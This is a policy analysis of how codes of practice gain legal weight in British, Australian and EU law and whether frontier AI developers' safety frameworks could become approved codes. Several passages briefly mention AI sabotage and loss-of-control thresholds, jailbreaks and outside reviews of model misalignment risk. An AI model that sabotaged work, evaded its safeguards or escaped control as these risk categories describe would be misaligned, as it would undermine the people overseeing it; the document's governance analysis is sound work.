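A code had more influence on the result in the Court of Appeal's *Broadfield v Meyrick Estate Management* (2011). In 2005, Mrs Broadfield fell as she left her first-floor office and fractured her spine. The main flight of stairs had a handrail, but the two steps at the top did not. The regulations required "suitable and sufficient" handrails, and the trial judge thought the existing one was enough. The approved code, however, called for a secure handrail on at least one side of every staircase, except where it would obstruct access.

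The Court of Appeal read the regulation and the code together and decided that the duty covered the top two steps. The employer could have defended itself by proving that a rail there would have blocked the way, but it had not called proper evidence of this. The code helped Mrs Broadfield establish a breach, but she still lost because she could not show that the breach had caused her injuries. The trial judge had watched her demonstrate how she fell and concluded that she could not have used a rail even if there had been one.

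A similar claim would be harder to bring today. Workers have never been able to sue directly for a breach of the general duties in the 1974 Act, but until 2013 they could normally sue if a breach of regulations injured them. If the regulation imposed strict liability, the employer was liable even if it had not been careless. Under the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, workers cannot sue for breaches of health and safety regulations that occur on or after 1 October 2013 unless regulations specifically allow it. The change followed Löfstedt's recommendation that the government review regulations that imposed strict liability.

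Most injured workers now have to prove negligence, meaning that their employer failed to take reasonable care. In a case like Mrs Broadfield's, the worker would have to show that a reasonable employer would have fitted a rail beside the top steps. Proving a breach of the regulation would no longer be enough, and the employer would no longer have to prove that a rail was impossible. The code would still be useful evidence of what a careful employer should have known and done.

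The 2013 change did not affect prosecutions. A company can therefore be guilty of breaching a regulation even if the worker it injured cannot prove negligence and so has no claim. Anyone drafting a duty for AI developers would have to decide separately whether people harmed by a model could sue over a breach of that duty.

### Inspection and sentencing

Inspectors can use an approved code before anyone goes to court. An inspector who thinks a company is breaking the law can serve an improvement notice, a formal order to put things right by a certain date. Section 23 of the Act allows the inspector to refer to an approved code when setting out what the company should do, and to offer a choice of remedies. Ignoring a notice is an offence. Depending on its wording, a notice may therefore require a company to follow advice in the code that it could otherwise have replaced with its own method.

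One such notice came before the High Court in *MWH UK Ltd v Wise* (2014). Workers refurbishing a water company's tunnel under the River Tyne had been exposed to asbestos. In November 2011 an inspector ordered MWH, which coordinated safety in the project's planning, to train the staff who assessed asbestos surveys or to comply by "some equally effective means". In the accompanying letter, the inspector quoted an approved code on who needed asbestos awareness training, including architects and surveyors, and told the firm to make sure its own staff had received it. The firm challenged the notice before an employment tribunal, which must reach its own decision but give due regard to the inspector's expertise. The tribunal upheld the notice with changes. It thought the firm's failing was the lack of a proper system rather than a lack of competence.

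Codes can also affect the sentence after a conviction or a guilty plea. Courts consider how far the defendant fell below the proper standard, and an approved code is a convenient record of that standard. A well-known code also makes it hard for a company to claim it did not know about a danger.

Faltec, a car parts manufacturer near Newcastle, pleaded guilty after two outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease in 2014 and 2015. Five people fell ill, and one spent ten days in intensive care. Bacteria had grown in the factory's water system, which contained capped-off lengths of pipe known as dead legs. According to Crimeline's *Faltec Europe Ltd v Health and Safety Executive*, an approved code on legionella had existed since 1991, and the edition then in force warned about dead legs. HSE had also warned Faltec about its pipes in 2012 and 2013. Faltec argued that its culpability was low because it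 had hired an apparently reputable contractor to treat the water. The judge placed its culpability at the very top of the medium category because Faltec had not supervised the contractor properly, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

The Court of Appeal still cut the fine for the outbreaks from £800,000 to £380,000, according to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2019). Expert evidence put the risk of death at up to 4 in 10,000 people exposed, and the court thought the judge should have treated this as a medium likelihood of harm, not a high one. The reduction had nothing to do with the code.

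## How much legal weight do other laws give to codes?

Section 17 makes it risky to depart from an approved code, but doesn't fully protect a company that follows one. Some other legislatures only let a court consider a code as evidence, while others protect anyone who follows it. Two Australian states require businesses to follow a code or do at least as well.

To compare these rules, imagine a law that requires workshops to give saw operators "suitable protection", and a code that recommends a fixed metal guard over the blade. Three workshops face prosecution:

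- Workshop A fitted the guard. The prosecutor proves that it leaves a gap on A's unusual saw, so the protection was not suitable.
- Workshop B uses a sensor that stops the blade when a hand comes near. Experts disagree about whether the sensor is suitable, or as safe as the guard, and the evidence is evenly balanced.
- Workshop C uses a cheaper sensor. The evidence shows that it gives suitable protection, but somewhat less than the guard would.

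The table gives the likely result if each system had this duty and, apart from any effect of the code, the prosecutor had to prove the breach. (For Ofcom's codes, "guilty" means that the regulator finds a breach.)

| Weight of the code | Where it applies | A: followed the code, but unsuitable | B: departed, evidence balanced | C: departed, suitable but less safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance | HSE's ordinary advice | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
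| Evidence | Highway Code, Ireland, Australia's model law | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Rebuttable presumption of breach | Great Britain's approved codes | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Deemed compliance | Victoria, Ofcom's online safety codes | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Duty to follow the code or do as well | Queensland, New South Wales | Guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty |

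Giving a code more legal weight can help a business as well as hurt it. Deemed compliance protects A, the British presumption hurts B, and only the Australian duty catches C.

### Guidance and evidence

HSE's ordinary guidance has no special effect in court, but it can still matter in a dispute. According to the law firm Howes Percival's *Health and Safety Guidance, Codes of Practice, Approved Codes of Practice* (2022), HSE often cites guidance when it takes enforcement action against a company, including guidance from trade associations the company does not belong to.

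The Highway Code, Britain's rules and advice for road users, has a stronger legal basis. Under section 38 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, failing to follow the code is not itself an offence, but any party to a civil or criminal case can use the failure to help establish or disprove liability. Defendants can therefore use it against the people suing them. In a Court of Appeal case published by The National Archives, the defence argued that three men hit near their car on a flyover were partly to blame because the code told them to move somewhere safer.

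Parliament has more say over the Highway Code than over HSE's codes. The minister must consult representative organisations and lay most changes before both Houses for forty days, and either House can block them.

Ireland's work safety law resembles section 17 but lacks the presumption. Under section 61 of its 2005 Act, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Use of codes of practice in criminal proceedings* (2005), a court can consider a defendant's failure to observe a code or its compliance with one, but neither shifts the burden of proof.

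Most of Australia shares a model work safety law. Section 275 lets courts use a code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and of what was reasonably practicable. Unlike in Britain, the prosecutor has to prove that the defendant could reasonably have done more.

### Why Queensland made its codes binding

Under Queensland's 1995 Act, a business that faced a risk covered by a code had to follow the code or use another method that gave the same protection. The state switched to the model law in January 2012, and its codes became evidence instead of obligations.

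This change made more difference to inspectors than to courts. Under the 1995 Act, an inspector could issue an improvement notice because a business had neither followed the code nor matched its standard another way. Under the model law, the inspector first had to find a breach of the Act or regulations, and could then refer to the code when telling the business how to fix it. Building unions complained that the change had weakened the codes. They called for the government to copy particular requirements into regulations to make them enforceable. Master Builders Queensland, an employers' group, thought the existing rule worked if people interpreted it correctly.

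In 2016 four people died on a ride at the Dreamworld theme park, and a falling concrete slab killed two workers at Eagle Farm racecourse. The government ordered a review of the whole system. Queensland Parliament's *Best Practice Review of Workplace Health and Safety Queensland* (2017) recommended restoring the 1995 rule, to make clear that codes were the minimum standard and to give inspectors a more direct way to enforce them. It offered no evidence that the codes' weaker status had caused accidents.

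The review also recommended that the state re-examine every code at least every five years, to keep up with new technology and working practices. Under the 1995 Act, codes had expired after ten years. Britain's section 16 requires neither regular re-examination nor expiry.

The new duty, section 26A, has applied since 1 July 2018, according to the Queensland Teachers' Union's *WHS codes of practice*. It was still in the August 2026 text of Queensland Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Act 2011* (2011). A business must comply with an approved code or manage the risk in another way that gives at least as high a standard of safety. Doing neither is an offence even if nobody was in danger. The maximum fine for a company is 5,000 penalty units, or about A$500,000 at the rate the 2017 review used. This triples if the failure exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury.

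Workshop C is guilty in Queensland because its sensor is less safe than the guard. In Britain it could defend itself by showing that the sensor met the legal duty. Howes Percival advises British employers that their alternative must be "every bit as effective" as the code, but section 17 only requires them to have complied with the law in some other way. The difference matters if a code recommends more than the law requires.

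Workshop B's position is less certain, because section 26A does not specify who must prove that an alternative is good enough. Under the model law, the prosecutor normally bears the burden of proof. Unions asked the 2017 review to reverse this, and the review found good arguments for doing so but left the question to a national review. Queensland therefore demands more of businesses than Britain does, but its rule may be harder to enforce when experts disagree.

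### New South Wales follows as Queensland reconsiders

New South Wales passed a similar section 26A in July 2025, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. SafeWork NSW's *Codes of practice* describes codes as "minimum performance standards" for businesses, much as Queensland's review does. Mallesons' *NSW approved safety codes of practice are now mandatory* says the state's regulator already regularly relied on codes as evidence that a business had not taken reasonably practicable steps.

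The new duty covers a growing number of codes. Baker McKenzie's *Australia NSW WHS codes of practice now legally binding on PCBUs* (2025) counted 30 codes in force. SafeWork NSW now lists 49, and 20 of them date from December 2025 or later.

Older codes became binding too, including some from 2017 and 2019. SafeWork NSW says "should" in a code now identifies a standard that a business must meet or match, while "may" still marks an optional step. Similarly, if a legislature made an AI developer's existing safety framework binding, sentences the developer wrote as statements of intent could become legal requirements, so somebody would have to review the wording first.

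Queensland may return to the model law. Queensland Treasury's *Opportunities to improve productivity of the construction industry* (2026) reports that the state's Productivity Commission recommended this after an inquiry into construction. The commission was concerned that safety provisions were becoming more burdensome without evidence of better outcomes. In June 2026 the education union IEU-QNT objected to what it called a government plan to make the state's codes optional. Its *Weakened protections for workers under government plan* (2026) argues that the change would affect all workers, including school staff who rely on a code about stress, bullying and violence.

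Neither document gives figures on how section 26A has affected injuries. The commission's criticism, as the Treasury summarises it, was about safety provisions in general. Queensland's experience therefore shows that a legislature can make codes binding and keep them binding for eight years, but it is weak evidence on whether binding codes make work safer.

### Deemed compliance in Victoria

Victoria did not adopt the model law. Under section 152 of its *Occupational Health and Safety Act 2004* (AustLII, 2004), anyone who complies with a "compliance code" has complied with the duty that the code addresses. The section has no exception for a business that knows the code is inadequate, so Workshop A would apparently have complied with its duty even if it had noticed the gap in its guard.

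WorkSafe Victoria's *Compliance codes* explains that the protection extends only as far as the code covers the duty. If the code covered guards but not training, Workshop A could still be guilty of failing to train its operators. Departing from a compliance code is not in itself a breach, so B and C do no worse than under ordinary guidance.

Victoria introduced compliance codes in July 2005 to give businesses more certainty about what the law required. According to OHS Reps' *Codes of Practice (1985 Act)*, the state had finished only eight by September 2008, when work on the national model law interrupted the programme.

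### How Ofcom's online safety codes work

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* applied deemed compliance to technology companies. The Act requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The main safety duties set goals. Section 10, for example, requires services where users share content to take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering illegal material, as HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025) explains. "Proportionate" is a broad term, and the codes recommend specific measures. Unlike HSE, which can choose whether to approve a code, Ofcom must write codes on subjects the Act names, including terrorism and child sexual abuse.

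Politicians have more control over Ofcom's codes than over HSE's. Ofcom consults on a draft, and the Secretary of State can direct changes, a power that Bird & Bird's *Online Safety Act 2023 index* (2024) lists under section 44. Parliament must also approve the codes before they take effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. The extra control makes sense because a company that follows one of these codes has met its legal duty.

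The Online Safety Act also has separate sections on reviewing codes and on making minor amendments to them. HSE could have used a similar power to make minor amendments to correct the old addresses and out-of-date references in its lead code.

Deemed compliance needs precise drafting because a company has to know exactly which measures will protect it. The draft code in Ofcom's *Annex 7 illegal harms consultation* specifies which services each measure applies to and includes an index that matches the measures to legal duties. The final codes on illegal content came into force on 17 March 2025, and the codes on protecting children followed on 25 July.

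Section 49 of the Act sets out the codes' legal effect for providers of regulated user-to-user and search services. Suppose a code recommended twenty measures against illegal content, and twelve were relevant to a particular video site. If the site took those twelve, it would have complied with its safety duty on illegal content without taking the other eight.

If the site took only eleven, it would lose this automatic protection but would not necessarily be in breach. *Online safety* (2025), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that the site could replace the twelfth measure with one of its own, provided it kept a record. The site would have to pay particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy. In judging the alternative, Ofcom would have to consider whether it covered all the relevant areas of the service and, where appropriate, included safeguards for those rights. The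 test is whether the site has met the underlying duty, and section 49 does not require the alternative to be as effective as the measure in the code.

Section 49 also addresses a conflict between duties. Removing more content may reduce illegal material but also interfere with lawful speech, which the Act separately requires services to protect. A service that follows the code also meets its free speech duty if it takes the relevant measures that include safeguards for lawful expression.

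### Does deemed compliance turn a code into a ceiling?

The usual objection to deemed compliance is that it gives companies no legal reason to do more than the code recommends, even though the underlying duty may be broader.

The Online Safety Act illustrates this problem. Section 49 covers the safety duties, but not the separate duty to assess the risk of illegal content. A video site could therefore carry out a thorough assessment, discover a danger that none of the recommended measures addressed, and do nothing about it. It would still have complied with its safety duty as long as it had taken the relevant measures in the code.

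Deemed compliance also makes the regulator's mistakes more serious. A lenient code under section 49 in effect lowers the statutory duty for everyone who follows it, whereas lenient ordinary guidance would leave the duty unchanged, and Ofcom could still take action against a company that had done too little. When Ofcom completed its illegal content codes, the regulatory news service MLex ran the headline *UK regulator's 'pragmatic' approach to online safety could reduce new act's impact*.

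There are good arguments for section 49. A company that faces a fine of 10 per cent of its revenue for failing to be "proportionate" may remove lawful posts to be safe, and a definite list of measures makes that less likely. Small services can follow the list instead of paying lawyers to interpret a broad duty. Ofcom can also raise the standard by adding measures to the code, and companies then have to adopt the relevant ones to keep their protection.

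The last argument depends on how quickly Ofcom can revise a code. The first codes took effect well over a year after Parliament passed the Act, and an update that has to go through consultation, ministers and Parliament will also take time. Until the update takes effect, companies can rely on the old version even if they know its weaknesses.

That delay would be a bigger problem for frontier AI. The handful of companies that build the most capable models can afford specialist advice, so they need the certainty less than a small forum does. They are also more likely than the regulator to notice when a recommended safeguard has stopped working. A legislature could reduce the problem by withdrawing protection from a developer that knew about a serious risk the code did not address. Neither section 49 nor Victoria's section 152 contains such an exception.

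## Are developers' safety frameworks the kind of document that could be approved?

A code with legal weight must be precise enough for a court or regulator to tell whether a company followed it. AI developers wrote their safety frameworks mainly to guide their own decisions and explain them to the public. A few of the practices in them could go into an approved code after some redrafting. Much of the rest is too vague, or too specific to one company for others to apply.

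### What a framework contains

METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025. All twelve included safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the document. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine covered when or how often the company would test its models. Only seven dealt with elicitation, which means testing a model in ways that bring out its full abilities. Without it, testers may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

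These elements work together as a set of if-then rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For those models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve several protections:

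- classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers
- access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers
- rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, or ways to trick a model past its safeguards
- security controls against the theft of model weights

The policy's other three thresholds cover help with novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research.

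Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its precautions against them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Outside experts must also review a Risk Report if it covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

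### Four companies compared

The entries below for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta date from METR's comparison, when OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was at version 2. Anthropic's entry is from July 2026.

| Company | What biological capability triggers stronger safeguards? | When does the company promise to hold a model back? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with a basic technical background | For its most capable models, if it has a clear lead or all its close competitors have strong safety measures |
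| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat | Before release at the "High" threshold, and during development at "Critical", until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | It sets conditions for halting both release and development |
| Meta | Help that would let small groups with low or moderate skills carry out complex biological work | If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk |

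All four biological triggers cover non-experts, but their baselines differ. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A model might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's if other tools already offered similar help.

The companies differ more on when to hold a model back. Anthropic's firm commitments depend on what its competitors are doing, though it says it might pause in other circumstances too. OpenAI's commitment looks stricter, but AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

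It is also too hard to find out who can make an exception. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, must also approve. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the analysis behind each threshold. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found it unclear who at most companies has the final decision or a veto.

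### Could a court use this text?

A safety framework is one company's statement about itself, whereas an approved code is written for every duty holder. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy reflects this difference by listing the company's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's plans for itself are fairly specific, but competitors could not easily follow them. For example, it promises classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which are its own technology. Its recommendations for the industry apply to every developer, but they mostly call for "a strong argument" that a model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. That resembles a goal-setting duty, so it might help a legislature write the duty that a code needs behind it, but it gives developers little practical guidance on how to comply. Anthropic also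 says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

Conditional wording is another problem. The presumption in section 17 depends on proof that the defendant departed from the code, and a prosecutor could not prove that a company did so by omitting a step it had only said it might consider. Most of the companies Stelling and colleagues studied used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps, including pausing development.

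Even a carefully defined threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic treats its threshold for automated research as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, and if automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. In November 2026, people reached different conclusions about this threshold and an earlier warning level within a week:

- On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.
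- On 6 November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the main threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.
- On 9 November, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain.
- On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

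Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic's two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But a criminal court would struggle to decide beyond reasonable doubt whether or when Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A code would work better with a trigger that a prosecutor could prove, such as a particular result on a particular test.

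Developers can also change their frameworks without anyone else's consent. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting the trust. Later edits would not change an approved version, but if approval could turn a voluntary framework into a legal standard, companies might move their more ambitious plans elsewhere or stop publishing them. OpenAI (2026) has already published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets legal requirements, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Where legal requirements go further than Anthropic's policy, the company also addresses them in separate documents.

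### How researchers graded the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them.

The scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, partly because many used words such as "severe" without a measurable test. Most scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Plans for preventing a loss of control over AI mostly described future research.

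These figures need careful reading because the researchers graded what companies had written, not what they did, and acknowledged that scoring involved judgment. Their benchmark was demanding for a young industry and came from an earlier paper led by a member of their team, Siméon Campos. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since it was graded.

The most useful result for an approving body is the researchers' "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found at any company on each criterion. That score was 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the ceiling was 75 per cent and the median 20. A regulator that could approve parts of different documents could therefore assemble a much better code than any single framework. But it would still have to write a good deal itself, because the best existing practices fall well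 short of the benchmark.

### Do developers keep their commitments?

The evidence on conduct is thinner than the evidence on wording, and most of it concerns Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic reviewed its compliance after the first year and found several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one set of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also relaxed some of the requirements it had missed, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval may have led to better tests, but an employer that fails to meet one of HSE's codes has no power to change the code.

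A much bigger change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 version no longer promises to keep that commitment even if competitors don't do the same. Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

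Anthropic has also met or gone beyond some of its current commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

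OpenAI has applied one of its thresholds to its own disadvantage. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. After more tests, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed at this level.

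But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

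Outside reviewers have had some influence but limited independence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion in its February 2026 report that the risk was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that review, though it did not block or redact anything.

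METR later got much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean the public has to take much of the assessment on trust. An approving body would need a legal right to see this kind of evidence and use it in court.

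Developers sometimes follow their frameworks even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, but they have been less reliable about keeping the requirements in place. Approval would address that problem directly, because a company could not change the approved text on its own.

### Why developers want flexible wording

Developers have practical reasons for avoiding detailed rules. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to prioritize frequency over thoroughness. It stopped specifying tests in advance because such tests might miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and because its most accurate tests changed often. It now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to state what a developer must show.

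OpenAI has a similar view of safety cases, which its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls an "aspirational north star". The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier training run. But it says these documents will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems behave in new ways as they become more capable.

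A developer can want flexible wording without opposing regulation. Anthropic's policy says that outside bodies should probably decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate. Anthropic's chief executive goes further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legislation on risk assessment, auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, and the pace of AI development.

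The argument is strong where nobody yet knows which method works, but weaker for passages about whether a company has to act at all. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the sections on safeguards do not commit OpenAI to much because they do not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

A British-style code could be specific and still leave developers free to use other methods. But developers often have no accepted way to prove that another method works, which is a reason to limit the code to practices that they and regulators know how to check.

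### Which practices could a regulator approve?

| Group | Practices |
|---|---|
| Shared and specific enough, after some drafting | Testing for biological weapons capability before release; controls on access to model weights; publishing and explaining changes to a framework |
| Shared but vague | Making safeguards strong enough; stopping when safeguards fail; outside review |
| Disputed | Taking competitors' behaviour into account; which risks need thresholds; whether thresholds should be numerical |

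Testing for biological weapons capability is a good candidate for an approved code because many developers already do it and their thresholds are similar. The code would have to set a baseline and specify which tests count. Security for model weights is also suitable, since much of it is ordinary computer security. In 2024, Anthropic planned to give staff only temporary access to weights, and to require a stated reason and a colleague's approval each time. An inspector could check this from access records, but a regulator would first need to find out how many other developers do the same.

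A rule on recording changes would be easy to write. All twelve frameworks had an update process, but Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation.

The vague practices need to be more precise before anyone could approve them. Nearly every developer agrees that dangerous models need strong safeguards, but OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which lets OpenAI decide how much is sufficient. A regulator could instead require the safeguards to withstand a set amount of attack by experts. For outside review, it could specify who chooses the reviewers, what they can see, and whether the company can stop them from publishing.

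A code based on existing practice is poorly suited to matters on which developers disagree, and some of these are important. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, which is not one of OpenAI's tracked categories. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores, while Microsoft prefers descriptive thresholds because they are more flexible. The disagreement over cyberattacks may be the most serious. OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards when Astra crossed the company's cyber threshold, but Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. If a regulator approved only what developers already agreed on, it would have to leave out a cyber threshold.

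## How close is the EU's code for general-purpose AI to an approved code?

The European Union already has a code on frontier AI with some legal weight, and it covers cyberattacks whether or not every developer has a threshold for them. Independent experts wrote the code, which sets out what a safety framework must contain. Each developer that signs it writes its own framework to match, and the EU did not approve any company's framework. Like a British approved code, the EU code is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow it must show that it complies with the law in another way.

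### The duties behind the code

The code is based on the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a company that offers one on the European market. It covers technical documentation, copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity. These are goal-setting duties, so the code has the kind of statutory "peg" that HSE looks for.

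A provider can show that it meets these duties in three ways, which *Article 55* lists in its second paragraph:

- It may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published.
- It may comply with a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. This gives it a presumption of conformity on the duties the standard covers.
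- If it does neither, it "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

The same choice applies to the duties in Article 53, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

### Does following the code create a presumption of conformity?

Following the code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards. Some commentators blur this difference. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, for example, claims that regulators will treat any provider that follows the code as having met its duties under the Act.

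Following the code gives a provider a recognised way to argue that it has complied, but the Commission still assesses that argument on the facts and could decide that the provider's safeguards were inadequate. If following the code created a presumption of compliance, the Commission would have to start by assuming that the provider had complied, and find evidence that it had not.

In practice the gap may be small. For providers that adhere to the code, the European Commission will focus on checking whether they do what the code requires, according to its *General FAQ*. But this is an enforcement policy, which the Commission could change without amending the Act.

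### The EU code beside section 17

| | British approved code | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the code its status? | HSE, with a minister's consent | The Commission's AI Office and the AI Board, which represents member states |
| What does following it achieve? | Strong evidence of compliance | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but not conclusive |
| What happens to a company that does not follow it? | In a criminal trial, the court treats the matter as proved unless the company shows it complied in another way | The company must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate |
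| Who decides whether the company broke the law? | A criminal court | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |
| What is the maximum penalty? | An unlimited fine, and two years in prison for individuals | A fine of 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under both systems, a company that departs from the code is expected to justify its own method, but in the EU this happens earlier. A British employer that ignores an approved code has to explain itself only if an inspector objects or a prosecutor brings a case, which may take years. In the EU, a provider that does not adhere to the code has to report its measures to the AI Office from the start. The Commission expects it to explain how they meet the Act's requirements, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the code. The provider may also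 face more requests for information and for access to its models. For frontier AI this is an advantage over section 17, because the regulator can examine an unusual safeguard before anything goes wrong.

The EU rule is also less precise. Section 17 applies to one passage of a code at a time, whereas Article 55 does not divide the code in this way or specify how convincing a provider's alternative has to be. If experts were evenly divided over a new safeguard, a British court applying section 17 would have to find against the defendant. No court has decided what would happen under Article 55. The Commission might argue that the provider had failed to demonstrate adequate means, and the provider could reply that the Commission must still establish an infringement before it can impose a fine.

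A provider's alternative to the code only has to be "adequate", which seems to mean good enough to meet the duty in the Act. It doesn't have to match the code, whereas in Queensland it would. A gap analysis may still push companies towards matching the code, because it compares their alternatives with it.

The penalties are administrative and do not include prison. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently broken the rules. The Commission can also fine a provider for failing to answer a formal request for information or for giving a misleading answer. When it sets the amount, it may treat commitments made under a code as a mitigating factor.

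The Commission investigates, decides whether there was a breach and sets the fine, whereas HSE has to persuade a court. Providers have some protection because the Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act and has unlimited jurisdiction over penalties, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out.

### How independent experts wrote the code

Article 56 of the Act gave the AI Office only until 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force, to have a code ready. If nobody had finished an adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed its own common rules. This gave developers a good reason to take part, since the Commission's rules might have suited them less.

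The AI Office invited participants at the end of July 2024 and opened a consultation, which drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary meeting on 30 September. Four groups shared the work, one each on transparency and copyright, identifying and assessing risks, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance.

Thirteen independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. The AI Office chose them but did not pay them. Most were computer scientists or specialists in AI governance, and a majority worked at institutions outside the EU. Unlike the committees that write European standards, they did not need consensus, and they adopted some rules that many participants opposed. Developers had separate workshops with the chairs, which critics saw as privileged access.

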